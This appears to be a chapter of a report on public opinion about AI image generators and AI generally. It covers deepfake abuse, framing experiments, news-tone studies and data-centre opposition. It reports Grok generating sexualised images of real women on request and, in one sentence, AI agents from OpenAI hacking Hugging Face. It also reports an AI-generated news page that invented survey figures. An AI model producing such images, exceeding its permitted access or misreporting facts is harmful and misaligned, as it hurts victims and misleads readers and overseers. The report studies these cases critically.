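The figures for fraud are larger, but they cover every kind of scam advertisement and don't show how many use AI. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements have appeared on users' screens billions of times in the EU. Some use generated or altered pictures in which public figures seem to recommend an investment. Meta can still contest the findings.

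Generated pictures also give people a reason to doubt real photographs. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally, which thousands of people had attended. Researchers call the advantage a politician gets from such a claim the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support when people had read about it, but not when they had seen a video of it. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing fake videos were common.

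Honest viewers will also make mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 news pictures are fake, and people judge each picture correctly 60% of the time, about as well as the readers who took the Astral Codex Ten art test. They will suspect 30 of the 50 fakes and 380 of the 950 real pictures, so more than nine in ten of the pictures they distrust will be real.

Since 2 December, EU law has also required the companies behind older generators to put a machine-readable mark on their output. This should help websites label pictures from companies that comply, but a picture with no mark could be a real photograph or a fake from someone who ignored the rule.

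Pictures can mislead without anyone intending it. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, asked the generator Stable Diffusion XL for portraits of 40 kinds of people, such as a doctor or a felon, and blended the portraits of each kind into one face. Software classed only six of the 40 faces as women, and faces for criminal or marginalised groups had darker skin. Blending exaggerates the pattern, because if 60% of the doctors are men, the blended doctor will probably look like a man. But a teacher who uses one picture per profession in a worksheet could still give pupils a distorted idea of who does which job.

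### Slop and edits nobody requested

Slop is the common name for low-effort generated content that people publish in bulk. A picture that takes seconds to make can be worth posting even if it earns a fraction of a cent, so someone can profitably post thousands and see which ones spread. Viewers lose time looking at them. DiResta and Goldstein studied more than 100 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 generated pictures, often without saying they were generated. One picture got 40 million views in 2023 and was among the most viewed posts on Facebook that quarter. If each view took two seconds, people spent about 22,000 hours looking at it.

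Viewers enjoyed some of those hours, since many "liked" the pictures and left friendly comments. Someone who enjoys a generated picture of a cottage has lost nothing, and anyone else can scroll past it in a second. The harm is clearer when viewers think the picture is real, or when slop hides what they were looking for, such as drawings made by people on Pixiv.

In August, Foley (2026) reported in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images* that users were complaining of "fake photos" that platforms had generated or edited without their consent. Nobody has published a reliable count, so it is unclear whether the complaints reflect a common practice or a rare fault.

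Phones have brightened faces and sharpened photographs for years, and most owners are glad of it. This is the usual defence of automatic editing, and it is a good one for small corrections. But if a dating site gave a man a stronger jaw, it would mislead the people he meets and might insult him too. Asking users first would solve most of this with little inconvenience, because anyone who wants the improved picture can press a button.

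### Electricity

Companies seldom publish how much electricity their image generators use. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported measurements showing that Stable Diffusion 3 used about 4,400 joules, or 1.2 watt-hours, to make one high-quality picture. An 800-watt microwave oven uses that much in five and a half seconds.

Current commercial generators may use more electricity, but their prices limit how much. Meta's Muse Image costs developers 1 cent a picture. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1 cent buys 125 watt-hours, slightly more than a kettle needs to boil a litre of water. Unless Meta sells at a loss, each picture must use far less than that, because the cent also has to pay for chips, buildings and staff.

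People make 4 billion pictures each week with OpenAI's tools. If each picture took 1.2 watt-hours, they would use about 250 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as 24,000 American homes. The company pays for the electricity, so only the side effects are external costs. If each kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $190 in damage, as the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023, the climate damage from one picture is about a hundredth of a cent, which is too small to matter much even for one of Carl's one-cent jokes.

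An illustrator who works for three hours on a 100-watt computer uses as much electricity as generating 250 pictures. This comparison favours the generator only when its picture replaces a drawn one, and most generated pictures don't. These figures exclude training the model and making the chips. People who live beside a data centre may care more about noise, water and their electricity bills. Most Americans in the October ABC News poll opposed building more data centres, but data centres run every kind of AI, and generating pictures is a small part of their work.

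### What people fear and whom they blame

Pollsters rarely ask people to rank the harms of generated pictures. Lost jobs are probably the most widely expected harm of AI in general, and most people also worry about false information and biased decisions. The most detailed recent study of such fears is *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). It describes earlier research in which people knew that image generators might displace workers but overlooked legal risks to themselves as users.

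Li and colleagues gave 960 American volunteers stories about an imaginary chatbot that went wrong in various ways. The volunteers were generally aware of faults they could see in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of faults that began earlier, such as how a developer had collected data. This could affect whom people blame. Someone who sees a fake nude knows that a user asked for it, but may not know that the company could have built the generator to refuse.

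The evidence on blame is mixed. Li and colleagues cite one study in which people overwhelmingly blamed an algorithm's developers or users for the harm it caused, which leaves little blame for the technology itself. In another, US adults gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave companies. Many of Li and colleagues' own volunteers wanted action from government, industry, users and the public. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a person can blame a man for making a fake picture of his neighbour and still want the government to make the AI company prevent the next one. None of the studies included questions about Grok.

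### Cameras are misused too

SpaceXSI said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that the law should punish people who try to make such pictures. Defenders of image generators often extend this reasoning, arguing that misuse shouldn't count against the generators themselves. People have used cameras to spy on their neighbours and Photoshop to paste actresses' heads onto naked bodies, yet hardly anyone thinks worse of either tool.

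The argument confuses blame with net benefit. A drunk driver may be entirely to blame for a death, but the death still counts as part of the harm cars do. Misuse counts against cameras too, but the good they do outweighs it. A generator's net benefit therefore depends on how much harm would not have happened without it.

Grok seems to have added a great deal of fake sexual material. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised pictures of women in nine days. The comparison of scale is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, and not all of Grok's pictures showed real women.

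Making fakes by hand also takes far more work than asking Grok for them. If a skilled Photoshop user needed an hour for each convincing fake, 900 people would have to work full-time for a year to make 1.8 million. Few of the people who typed a request to Grok would have learned to do this or paid someone else to do it.

Fontana and colleagues explain how Grok made the abuse easier. An abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, one public reply replaced all these steps. The number of pictures rose fourteenfold after Musk's post and fell significantly when X limited the feature to paying users. The totals include harmless pictures, but the changes suggest that many users were acting on a whim and would not have looked for another tool.

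Companies that run generators on their own computers also have control that camera makers lack. Canon can't see what its customers photograph, but xAI's system received every request and could have refused it. After the January restrictions, Grok ignored most requests to put women in bikinis. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that most major developers had blocked sexual pictures from the start, while xAI advertised a "spicy mode", and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". No court has ruled on these claims yet. Fedorczyk similarly argues in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* that developers should build in safeguards from the beginning. A user who asks Grok to undress a colleague is still fully responsible for the request, even if the company was reckless.

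Nine accounts made a fifth of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. X could have prevented those cases by closing the accounts, even if, as a defender of Grok might argue, the problem is a handful of bad people.

The comparison with cameras works better for models that people download and run at home. The developers of these models choose the training pictures and decide whether to release the model, but they can't refuse requests after its release. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that such models, which lacked adequate safeguards, produced most of the fake sexual material on the 4chan board. Some people will turn to these models when Grok refuses their requests, so the number of refusals overstates the harm prevented.

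If 3% of Grok's public pictures harmed someone, then by the formula $b - sh$ the public lost whenever the average harm was more than about 33 times the average benefit. Even if each picture was worth $1 to its user, the harm to each victim would only have to exceed $33. Few people would accept $33 to let a stranger publish a sexualised picture of them, so the public fairly clearly lost. Grok could have refused those requests and still fulfilled the other 97%.

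## How news and social media frame AI work

Most people learn about lawsuits against AI companies, AlphaFold and Grok's fake nudes from news stories, videos and posts rather than first-hand, and whoever made those has chosen which facts to put first. A frame presents an issue by selecting some aspects of it, which suggests what the problem is and who is responsible. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) describes two frames that recur in stories about new technology. The social progress frame presents an invention as something that will improve lives, while the Pandora's box frame presents it as the release of something nobody can control.

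### One product, three frames

Suppose a company called Fernlight releases an image generator. It trained the generator on 200 million pictures from the web without asking or paying the artists. A new method allows the generator to draw hands correctly, and it makes a picture in three seconds for free. Three newspapers could report this as follows:

- Scientific progress: "Fernlight's researchers have solved an old problem in computer-made pictures. After training on 200 million examples, their new model can draw a human hand."
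- Theft from artists: "Fernlight copied 200 million pictures without asking or paying the people who made them. Its new generator can now do their work in three seconds."
- Consumer convenience: "Forgot a birthday? Fernlight's free generator makes a card in three seconds, and everyone on it will have the right number of fingers."

All three reports fit the facts, but the first describes the 200 million pictures as examples, the second describes them as other people's work, and the third doesn't mention them. People who read only the first report will probably think about a drawing error and the researchers who fixed it, while those who read only the second will probably think about a wrong and the company that committed it.

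Tone is separate from the frame. A newspaper could use the theft frame and sound hopeful ("Artists may soon win payment from Fernlight"), or use the progress frame and sound disappointed ("Fernlight's model still can't draw feet"). A program that sorts stories only by tone would group the hopeful story about payment with the one about the birthday card, even though their frames differ.

Agenda-setting happens earlier, when editors decide which topics to cover. Zhou and colleagues quote an old remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. If a newspaper runs 20 stories about Fernlight and one about AlphaFold, its readers may think of image generators when a pollster mentions AI, even if all 21 stories are fair. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 1% of US adults named medicine or health care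 as the first type of AI that came to mind, far fewer than named images and videos. Respondents' own use of AI must account for some of that difference.

Fiction shapes views of AI more slowly than news and social media do. Someone who saw *The Terminator* as a teenager had an idea of AI decades before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) cites the argument that dramatic stories need certain kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots or almighty systems. It would be hard to build such a story around a program that slightly improves weather forecasts.

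### Four tweets about image generators

Brewer and colleagues tested whether frames change opinions of image generators. They surveyed 1,035 US adults from 8 to 18 December 2022, using online panels with quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. They assigned people at random to see one of four real tweets or none, with about 200 people in each group:

- Real art: Suhail Doshi, founder of the company Playground AI, showed two generated pictures and wrote that making AI art "is real art". He said he had spent about an hour and a half adjusting them.
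- Artists' concerns: the artist R. J. Palmer showed four generated pictures that he thought looked entirely human-made, and said he was "extremely concerned".
- Artists' outrage: CNN reported that artists were furious to learn that their work had helped to train AI.
- Competing views: The New York Times reported Allen's prize in Colorado, with both the accusation of cheating and his reply that he had broken no rules.

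Everyone then read one sentence explaining that image generators use existing pictures from the internet, and answered five questions. These are the answers from all the groups together:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support developing AI art generators? | 36% | 20% |
| Can AI-generated images be real art? | 45% | 24% |
| Should they be allowed to compete against human art? | 23% | 50% |
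| Will image generators steal artists' styles? | 47% | 21% |
| Will they take jobs from artists? | 51% | 21% |

Brewer and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 4, then averaged the first three into a measure of support for AI art and the last two into a measure of negative beliefs. The table shows how far each group differed from the people who saw no tweet, other things being equal.

| Tweet | Support for AI art | Negative beliefs |
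|---|---|---|
| Real art | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| Artists' concerns | −0.28 | +0.18 |
| Artists' outrage | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Competing views | −0.08 | +0.01 |

A difference of 0.23 is what would result if 23 people in every 100 moved one step up the scale on all three questions. Only the effects of the first two tweets on support were clearly larger than chance would produce. With eight comparisons, some caution is reasonable even about those. If no tweet had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is

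$$1-0.95^8\approx 0.34$$

The comparison between Doshi's tweet and Palmer's is much more reliable. Support differed by 0.51 between those two groups, more than five times the standard error, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Negative beliefs also differed between these groups, by 0.32. In the paper's results table, people who saw the worried artist's tweet had more negative beliefs than those who saw Doshi's, as one would expect, but the paper's text reverses the two groups.

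CNN's tweet was the only one about training on artists' work, yet it had practically no effect on the belief that generators steal styles and take jobs. One possible reason is that all the groups, including the one that saw no tweet, read before answering that generators use existing pictures, so CNN's tweet may have added little new information.

### Technology news and science fiction

In the survey, people who followed technology news very closely scored 0.69 higher on support for AI art than those who didn't follow it at all, and 0.42 higher on negative beliefs. Frequent viewers of science fiction also scored higher on both measures, by 0.39 on support and 0.21 on negative beliefs.

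These results are less contradictory than they look, because support for AI art and negative beliefs were almost unrelated across the whole sample. Many people must therefore have thought both that generated pictures can be art and that artists will lose work. Brewer and colleagues suggest that technology news contains both the progress frame and the Pandora's box frame, and that science fiction has both helpful machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*, and murderous ones.

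The way people answer surveys could also explain these results. Four of the five questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people who readily agree may also exaggerate how closely they follow the news, which would raise their scores on everything. People weren't randomly assigned to follow the news or watch the films, so the survey can't show that either one changed their minds. Those who already find AI interesting may choose to read about it.

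Palmer's tweet also lowered support more among people who watched a lot of science fiction, perhaps because his worry matched stories they already knew. This finding comes from a supplementary analysis that tested several such links, so another study needs to confirm it.

### What one exposure can show

Random assignment makes it likely that the tweets caused the differences in support, but we can't tell which part of a tweet mattered, because Doshi's message, job and two pictures all differed from Palmer's. The tweets also contained different information, whereas the three reports about Fernlight use the same facts. Someone who learns from CNN that companies trained AI on artists' work may change her mind because of that fact, regardless of how it is framed.

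People in the experiment answered within minutes of seeing a tweet, and they had been asked to look at it. On a real feed, they might have scrolled past. A simple model shows how much depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose every tweet like Doshi's adds 0.23 to a person's support, and half of any effect wears off each week. After four weeks, a single tweet has almost no effect left:

$$\frac{0.23}{2^4}\approx 0.01$$

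If she sees one such tweet every week, the effect just after each new one builds up toward

$$\frac{0.23}{1-0.5}=0.46$$

If she sees a tweet like Palmer's just as often, the two roughly cancel. The rate of one half is a guess, because Brewer and colleagues asked their questions only once. Earlier research they cite is mixed on how long framing effects last.

### Newer experiments

Facts and arguments about AI seem to change opinions more than the choice of words does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common complaint that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. They recruited American volunteers on Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about the language models behind chatbots or about recommendation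 systems such as Netflix's. Half of them got a version with human-like wording, for example about how models "think", and the rest got the same content with that wording removed.

The researchers asked for opinions before and after the reading and compared the changes using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$BF_{10}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the text has an effect})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the text has no effect})}$$

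A value well above 1 is evidence for an effect and one well below 1 is evidence against it, whereas an ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that an effect is absent. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including one article that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing. But the results favoured little or no change in whether they expected AI to replace human workers, and were inconclusive on whether they thought humans might lose control of AI.

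The analysis of the frightening articles compared readers' answers with those they had given an hour or less earlier, not with the answers of people who had read something else. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. The Bayes factor is so large that the answers surely changed, but the change in answers may overstate the change in what people believed.

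People can recognise a frame without accepting it, as most can when they read an advertisement. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants read positive or negative news articles about robots that work beside people in factories. They rated the positive articles much more favourably, especially in how the articles made them feel. The paper presents this as evidence that the framing shaped their views, but the ratings alone show only that participants noticed the difference.

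### What news about AI contains

Experiments can show how a frame affects people who see it, but not which frames people usually see. To find that out, researchers code large collections of news, sorting each story by topic, tone or frame. Such studies are fairly rare in research on public attitudes. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies, of which only about eight (3.2%) analysed news media.

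In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They found 8,924 articles about AI and added 4,000 from the same search that were mainly about something else. They then used two language models to state the moral of each story in one sentence, reduce it to keywords, and classify the article as positive, neutral or negative. People who checked a sample found 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's relevant, but the two models often ranked different keywords highest.

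North American stories were more likely to have morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while stories from elsewhere more often had morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation. The table gives the estimated share of negative articles.

| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

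North American news was much more negative about AI than news from the other regions, but it was even more negative about other subjects. Americans who think journalists are especially hard on AI may be noticing how negative the news is in general. The regions aren't perfectly comparable, because English-language news organisations in China are mostly state-controlled and write partly for foreigners, so their positive tone may reveal little about what Chinese readers see.

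Piper and Pearman also tested whether general negativity explains the cautionary morals. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have one, and the gap fell to 5.0 points after adjusting for whether the article was negative. This drop does not show that negativity explains two-thirds of the gap, because the same models rated both the moral and the negativity from the same article, and an article with a cautionary moral will usually count as negative. Adjusting for negativity therefore removes some of the caution the researchers wanted to explain. The comparison with other articles is better evidence.

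### Science stories and stories about generative tools

In Piper and Pearman's breakdown of North American articles by industry, the best available comparison, stories involving health care were mostly positive, while those involving media, entertainment and law leaned negative, and those involving politics were the most negative. This fits the idea that AI gets better press for its potential to cure people than for generating images. But stories involving retail, finance and computer chips were also fairly positive, so the division isn't simply between research and products.

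Part of the explanation may be where the stories come from. News about a medical study often begins with a press release from the researchers' own university, which has an incentive to present it as progress. News about an image generator may begin with a lawsuit or an angry artist. Journalists also work in the media industry, and some are writing about a threat to their own jobs. That could affect which stories they find important, though it doesn't make their stories wrong.

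Zhou and colleagues' study of language models in health shows that tone varies by source even within one subject. It covers English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024: 2,254 news articles, 634 research press releases, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos and 12,054 Reddit posts. TikTok and YouTube were the most positive, while news was about neutral on average. The tone generally became more positive over the two years. The risk each source mentioned most often was that the information might be wrong.

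The measure of tone is crude because a program produces it by counting emotional words. A video that calls a recipe "great" counts as positive even if the speaker has doubts about the chatbot that wrote it. The ranking of sources is still plausible, since people rarely make a positive video about a tool they have stopped using.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguished episodic frames, which present a particular person or event, from thematic ones, which place events in a wider context. Episodic frames were more common in every source. News articles had the highest share of thematic frames, at 31.5%. The choice of frame can affect whom people blame. In experiments with American television news, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw episodic stories about poverty were more likely to hold poor people responsible for it. Similarly, a story about one man who used Grok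 to digitally undress a colleague could direct attention to the man, while a story about how Grok handled millions of requests could direct it to the company.

An older study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen counted whom journalists quoted, which neither Zhou and colleagues nor Piper and Pearman did. It used stories from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Image generators became famous four years later, and artists have since become an obvious group to interview. For example, Brewer and colleagues mention stories in The Washington Post and on NBC News that quoted artists who feared for their jobs or accused generators of "art theft".

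Coverage varies over time as well as by subject. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times, which found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside hope for uses such as health care. Brewer and colleagues describe AI news of the late 2010s as more optimistic than pessimistic, and Piper and Pearman cite later work that found growing negativity. The studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) disagree on whether left-wing and right-wing outlets frame AI differently.

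### The thief and the student

News organisations no longer control most of the argument about image generators. Laba (2025), in *Whose imagination?*, studied YouTube discussions among people who had adopted or resisted the generators. Supporters described them as the natural next step in creative tools and said they would make people more productive and open art to everyone. Laba notes that this echoes what Silicon Valley companies say about their own products. Critics talked about lost jobs, unpaid artists and "industrial art".

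The two sides had more in common than these frames suggest. Laba found that both were trying to work out how people could adopt the tools ethically, including through demands that companies be accountable and that governments update their rules. Someone who thinks generators make art more democratic can still want the companies to pay artists. Because people who join YouTube discussions are self-selected, the study describes the arguments they made, not how many people accept each one.

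In arguments about training, critics often compare the generator to a thief, while defenders compare it to an art student who learns by looking. The Guardian's *Is AI the Greatest Art Heist in History?* (2026) makes the first comparison, with a subtitle about technologies "plundering the art world". Each comparison assumes an answer to the dispute about consent, because taking someone's property requires permission and learning by looking at art does not.

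Both framings also treat the generator as a person, which it isn't. If there was a theft, a company committed it, and the same company made any decision that the images were free to learn from. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites Johnson and Verdicchio, who recommend describing an AI system as a combination of computer programs and the people behind them. They argue that people may otherwise confuse the machine's independence with the choices of the humans who cause the harm. *Generative AI and Creative Work* cites a related argument that companies can more easily avoid responsibility when the public sees AI as magical and beyond human control.

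This concern is reasonable, but the experiment by Hou and colleagues gives it little support. Readers ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and human-like wording made no clear difference to the rankings. However, the explanations they read were neutral and contained no accusations. To test the effect of portraying AI as a thief, an experiment would have to compare "AI steals from artists" with "Fernlight copied artists' pictures" and ask who should pay.

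### A collapse in optimism that Pew didn't find

Some reports on public opinion of AI are inaccurate. Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on society. *Pew*, an article on the AI news site gentic.news, reported this as a fall of 21 points in two years. The table compares the article's figures with Pew's.

| | Pew | gentic.news |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 5,119 | 10,133 |
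| Report published | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| Positive in 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| Positive in 2024 | 17% | 37% |
| Positive in 2022 | None listed | 45% |

The 2024 figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*. It isn't exactly comparable with the 2026 figure, because Pew asked about AI's impact on "the United States" in 2024 and on "society" in 2026, and it lists no earlier results for the "society" wording. If the surveys were about equally precise, chance alone could produce a difference of 1.7 points, so the fall from 17% to 16% is not evidence of change. The negative share rose from 35% to 40%, which chance would not easily explain, though the new wording might.

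Other Pew results also make a collapse implausible. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 9% of adults felt more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% in 2024. If optimism about society had fallen by more than half, some sign of it should have appeared in these figures.

The source of the false figures is unclear. In Pew's results for November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 45% were equally concerned and excited. A person or program may have copied these figures from the wrong question, or invented figures that happened to match. The page is labeled "AI-Generated" and credits a social media account for its survey details. According to the page, the site checked the article against its own database.

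The article then attributes the collapse to two scandals from 2025 and warns AI companies that the numbers are "existential" for them. This explanation is worthless if opinion didn't fall, but readers had little reason to doubt the article, since the 16% figure was correct and the explanation sounded sensible.

More careful outlets made smaller mistakes. Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it* reported that "most" people expected AI to make society worse, when 40% did. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gave the right figure for 2024, but reported that 42% of chatbot users search for information with chatbots. In fact, 42% of all adults do, and 86% of chatbot users. Neither mistake changes the general picture much, unlike the invented collapse, which presents a stable opinion as a sudden loss of faith.

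### Does coverage drive opinion?

Coverage and opinion could be linked because news changes what people think, because editors choose stories their audience already agrees with, or because events change both. The regional differences Piper and Pearman report fit all three explanations. Americans are more worried about AI than people in most countries, and their news about it is more negative, but either could have come first.

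The amount people hear about AI doesn't seem to be what makes them worried. Pew's surveys asked about both:

| Survey | Had heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% |

In the first eight months, the share who had heard a lot rose by 7 points and concern rose by 14. Over the next two years, that share rose by another 14 points, but concern fell slightly. If more coverage by itself made people worry, concern should have kept rising. What people heard could still have mattered, since the stories of early 2023 may have been more alarming than later ones. People also hear about AI from friends, employers and AI products, so the first column doesn't measure exposure to news alone.

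To separate the explanations with such data, a researcher could estimate an equation like this one:

$$O_t=a+b\,O_{t-1}+c\,N_{t-1}+d\,E_t$$

Here $O_t$ is the share of people who are concerned at time $t$, $N_{t-1}$ is how negative the news was in the previous period, and $E_t$ measures events. If $c$ is clearly positive, negative news tends to come before worry, after allowing for events and for how worried people already were. A second equation, with news on the left, would test whether worry comes before negative news. But Pew has asked its question only six times, which gives five changes, far too few to estimate four unknown numbers reliably.

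Events are hard to measure too, because researchers mostly learn about them from the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* points out that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm done by AI, rely on newspaper articles. If journalists became more interested in AI's failures, the database would grow even if AI failed no more often.

Experiments avoid this problem, and those using tweets and frightening articles show that reading about AI can change opinions, at least for a few minutes. In a much larger experiment, published in 2017, King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on topics other than AI, such as immigration and climate, at randomly chosen times. Social media posts about those topics rose by about a fifth on the first day. This is good evidence that news affects what people discuss outside the laboratory,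 and a similar experiment with AI stories should be possible.

Evidence also suggests that news outlets match their coverage to their audience's views. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the political slant of American newspapers closely matched the politics of people in their markets and depended little on who owned them. Editors whose readers dislike AI may similarly learn that stories about image generators and art theft get more clicks than stories about AI research on proteins, though nobody seems to have tested this.

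The release of ChatGPT most likely set off both the 2023 coverage of AI and the worry about it. Coverage probably affected what people worried about, since few could have learned from using a chatbot that artists were suing the makers of image generators. To measure this effect, researchers could pay random groups of people to follow different AI news for several months, then ask for their opinions again after the payments stop.

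## Whether public opinion should decide which AI work is worthwhile

Public opinion already affects where companies can build data centres and sometimes changes how they run their products. There is much less evidence that it changes what AI researchers study.

### Opposition to data centres

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, and in the United States they usually need local government approval to build one. ABC News reports that in October 2026 about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September in Quinnipiac University's polls.

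Local opposition led Amazon to abandon a data centre plan in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan*, Amazon bought 122 acres there in March for about four times their assessed value. On 28 July it applied to build four data centres under rules that required no public hearing or vote. Residents and county supervisors fought the plan, and Amazon dropped it 12 weeks later. Most of the land will now go to housing and other development. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* adds that Amazon will give the county 25 acres and pay $5 million into its housing fund.

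An Amazon vice president said the company never decided the project was a bad idea. According to another report, its development chief admitted that Amazon probably wouldn't have bought the land for data centres if it had known what it knows now. Both accounts could be true, though Ehsan thinks they conflict. A company can regret a purchase because of the opposition it met and still think the plan was sound.

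Elsewhere the influence of opinion is less direct. *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026) reports that the developer Diode Ventures blamed its withdrawal on Governor Greg Abbott's tougher stance toward rural data centres. Abbott was presumably responding to voters, though this is an inference. *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a huge project in another Virginia county faced fierce opposition but was defeated in court because of a mistake over newspaper notices. The number of opponents had no legal weight, though without them there would probably have been no lawsuit.

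Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives examples from several states, including New York, which has paused new data centres of the largest kind. News From The States reports a campaign group's estimate that nearly 77% of Maryland residents live under some kind of pause. Amazon withdrew from a planned campus in Maryland, but that did not end the project, because county leaders still want to build it.

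National totals need some care because they can combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still be built. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects and $68 billion for the second quarter, but Uko's headline, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026), omits the word "delayed". For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimates that $64 billion in planned investment stopped.

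Meanwhile, construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of the capacity in the main US markets was vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest place to build. So opposition has stopped particular projects, but some of the construction may have moved elsewhere.

Blocking a data centre is also a poor way to choose between kinds of AI work. *Amazon cancels data center in Louisa County* (Janney, 2025) reports that Amazon gave up a third campus in the Virginia county in 2025 while still building two others, and that residents complained of noise, traffic and damage to their quality of life. They would have had the same complaints if the computers were designing medicines. A company short of computing power also decides for itself what to cut, and it might keep a profitable image generator and drop a research project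 on proteins.

### Slower development and outside standards

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults from a probability sample, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% against 54%), but majorities in both parties did. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February.

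In a September Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. An even larger share, 86%, would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

It is harder to show that these opinions have changed anything. On 29 September, the day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including safety assessments by outsiders. Earlier polls may have encouraged the agreement, but so may an incident in July, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. The agreement also falls short of what the public wanted, since 86% supported a requirement. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by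 a group that advocates AI regulation, voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

Politicians seem to think that voters care about AI. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion before November's midterm elections. It is unclear whether those candidates will vote for slower development, and the public isn't confident that they will. In Labow's figures, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

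### Changes to products, and to what companies talk about

Users' complaints can change a product quickly. DeviantArt took two days to stop including members' pictures in training data by default, and X restricted Grok within weeks of the outcry over the sexual pictures it generated. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software. Each company changed a product or the terms of its use, and research on the underlying methods continued.

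Companies also have a reason to talk about the work people like. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI if the results didn't improve people's lives (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'*, he wanted developers to focus on health, education and productivity.

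The remark is good evidence that the head of Microsoft thinks public opinion could limit the company's work, but not that the company has changed any of that work. A company worried about its reputation could do more medical research or, much more cheaply, issue more press releases about the medical research it already does. To tell which it did, someone would have to compare its spending on each kind of research before and after opinion turned, and companies rarely publish such figures.

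### Why the public might deserve a say

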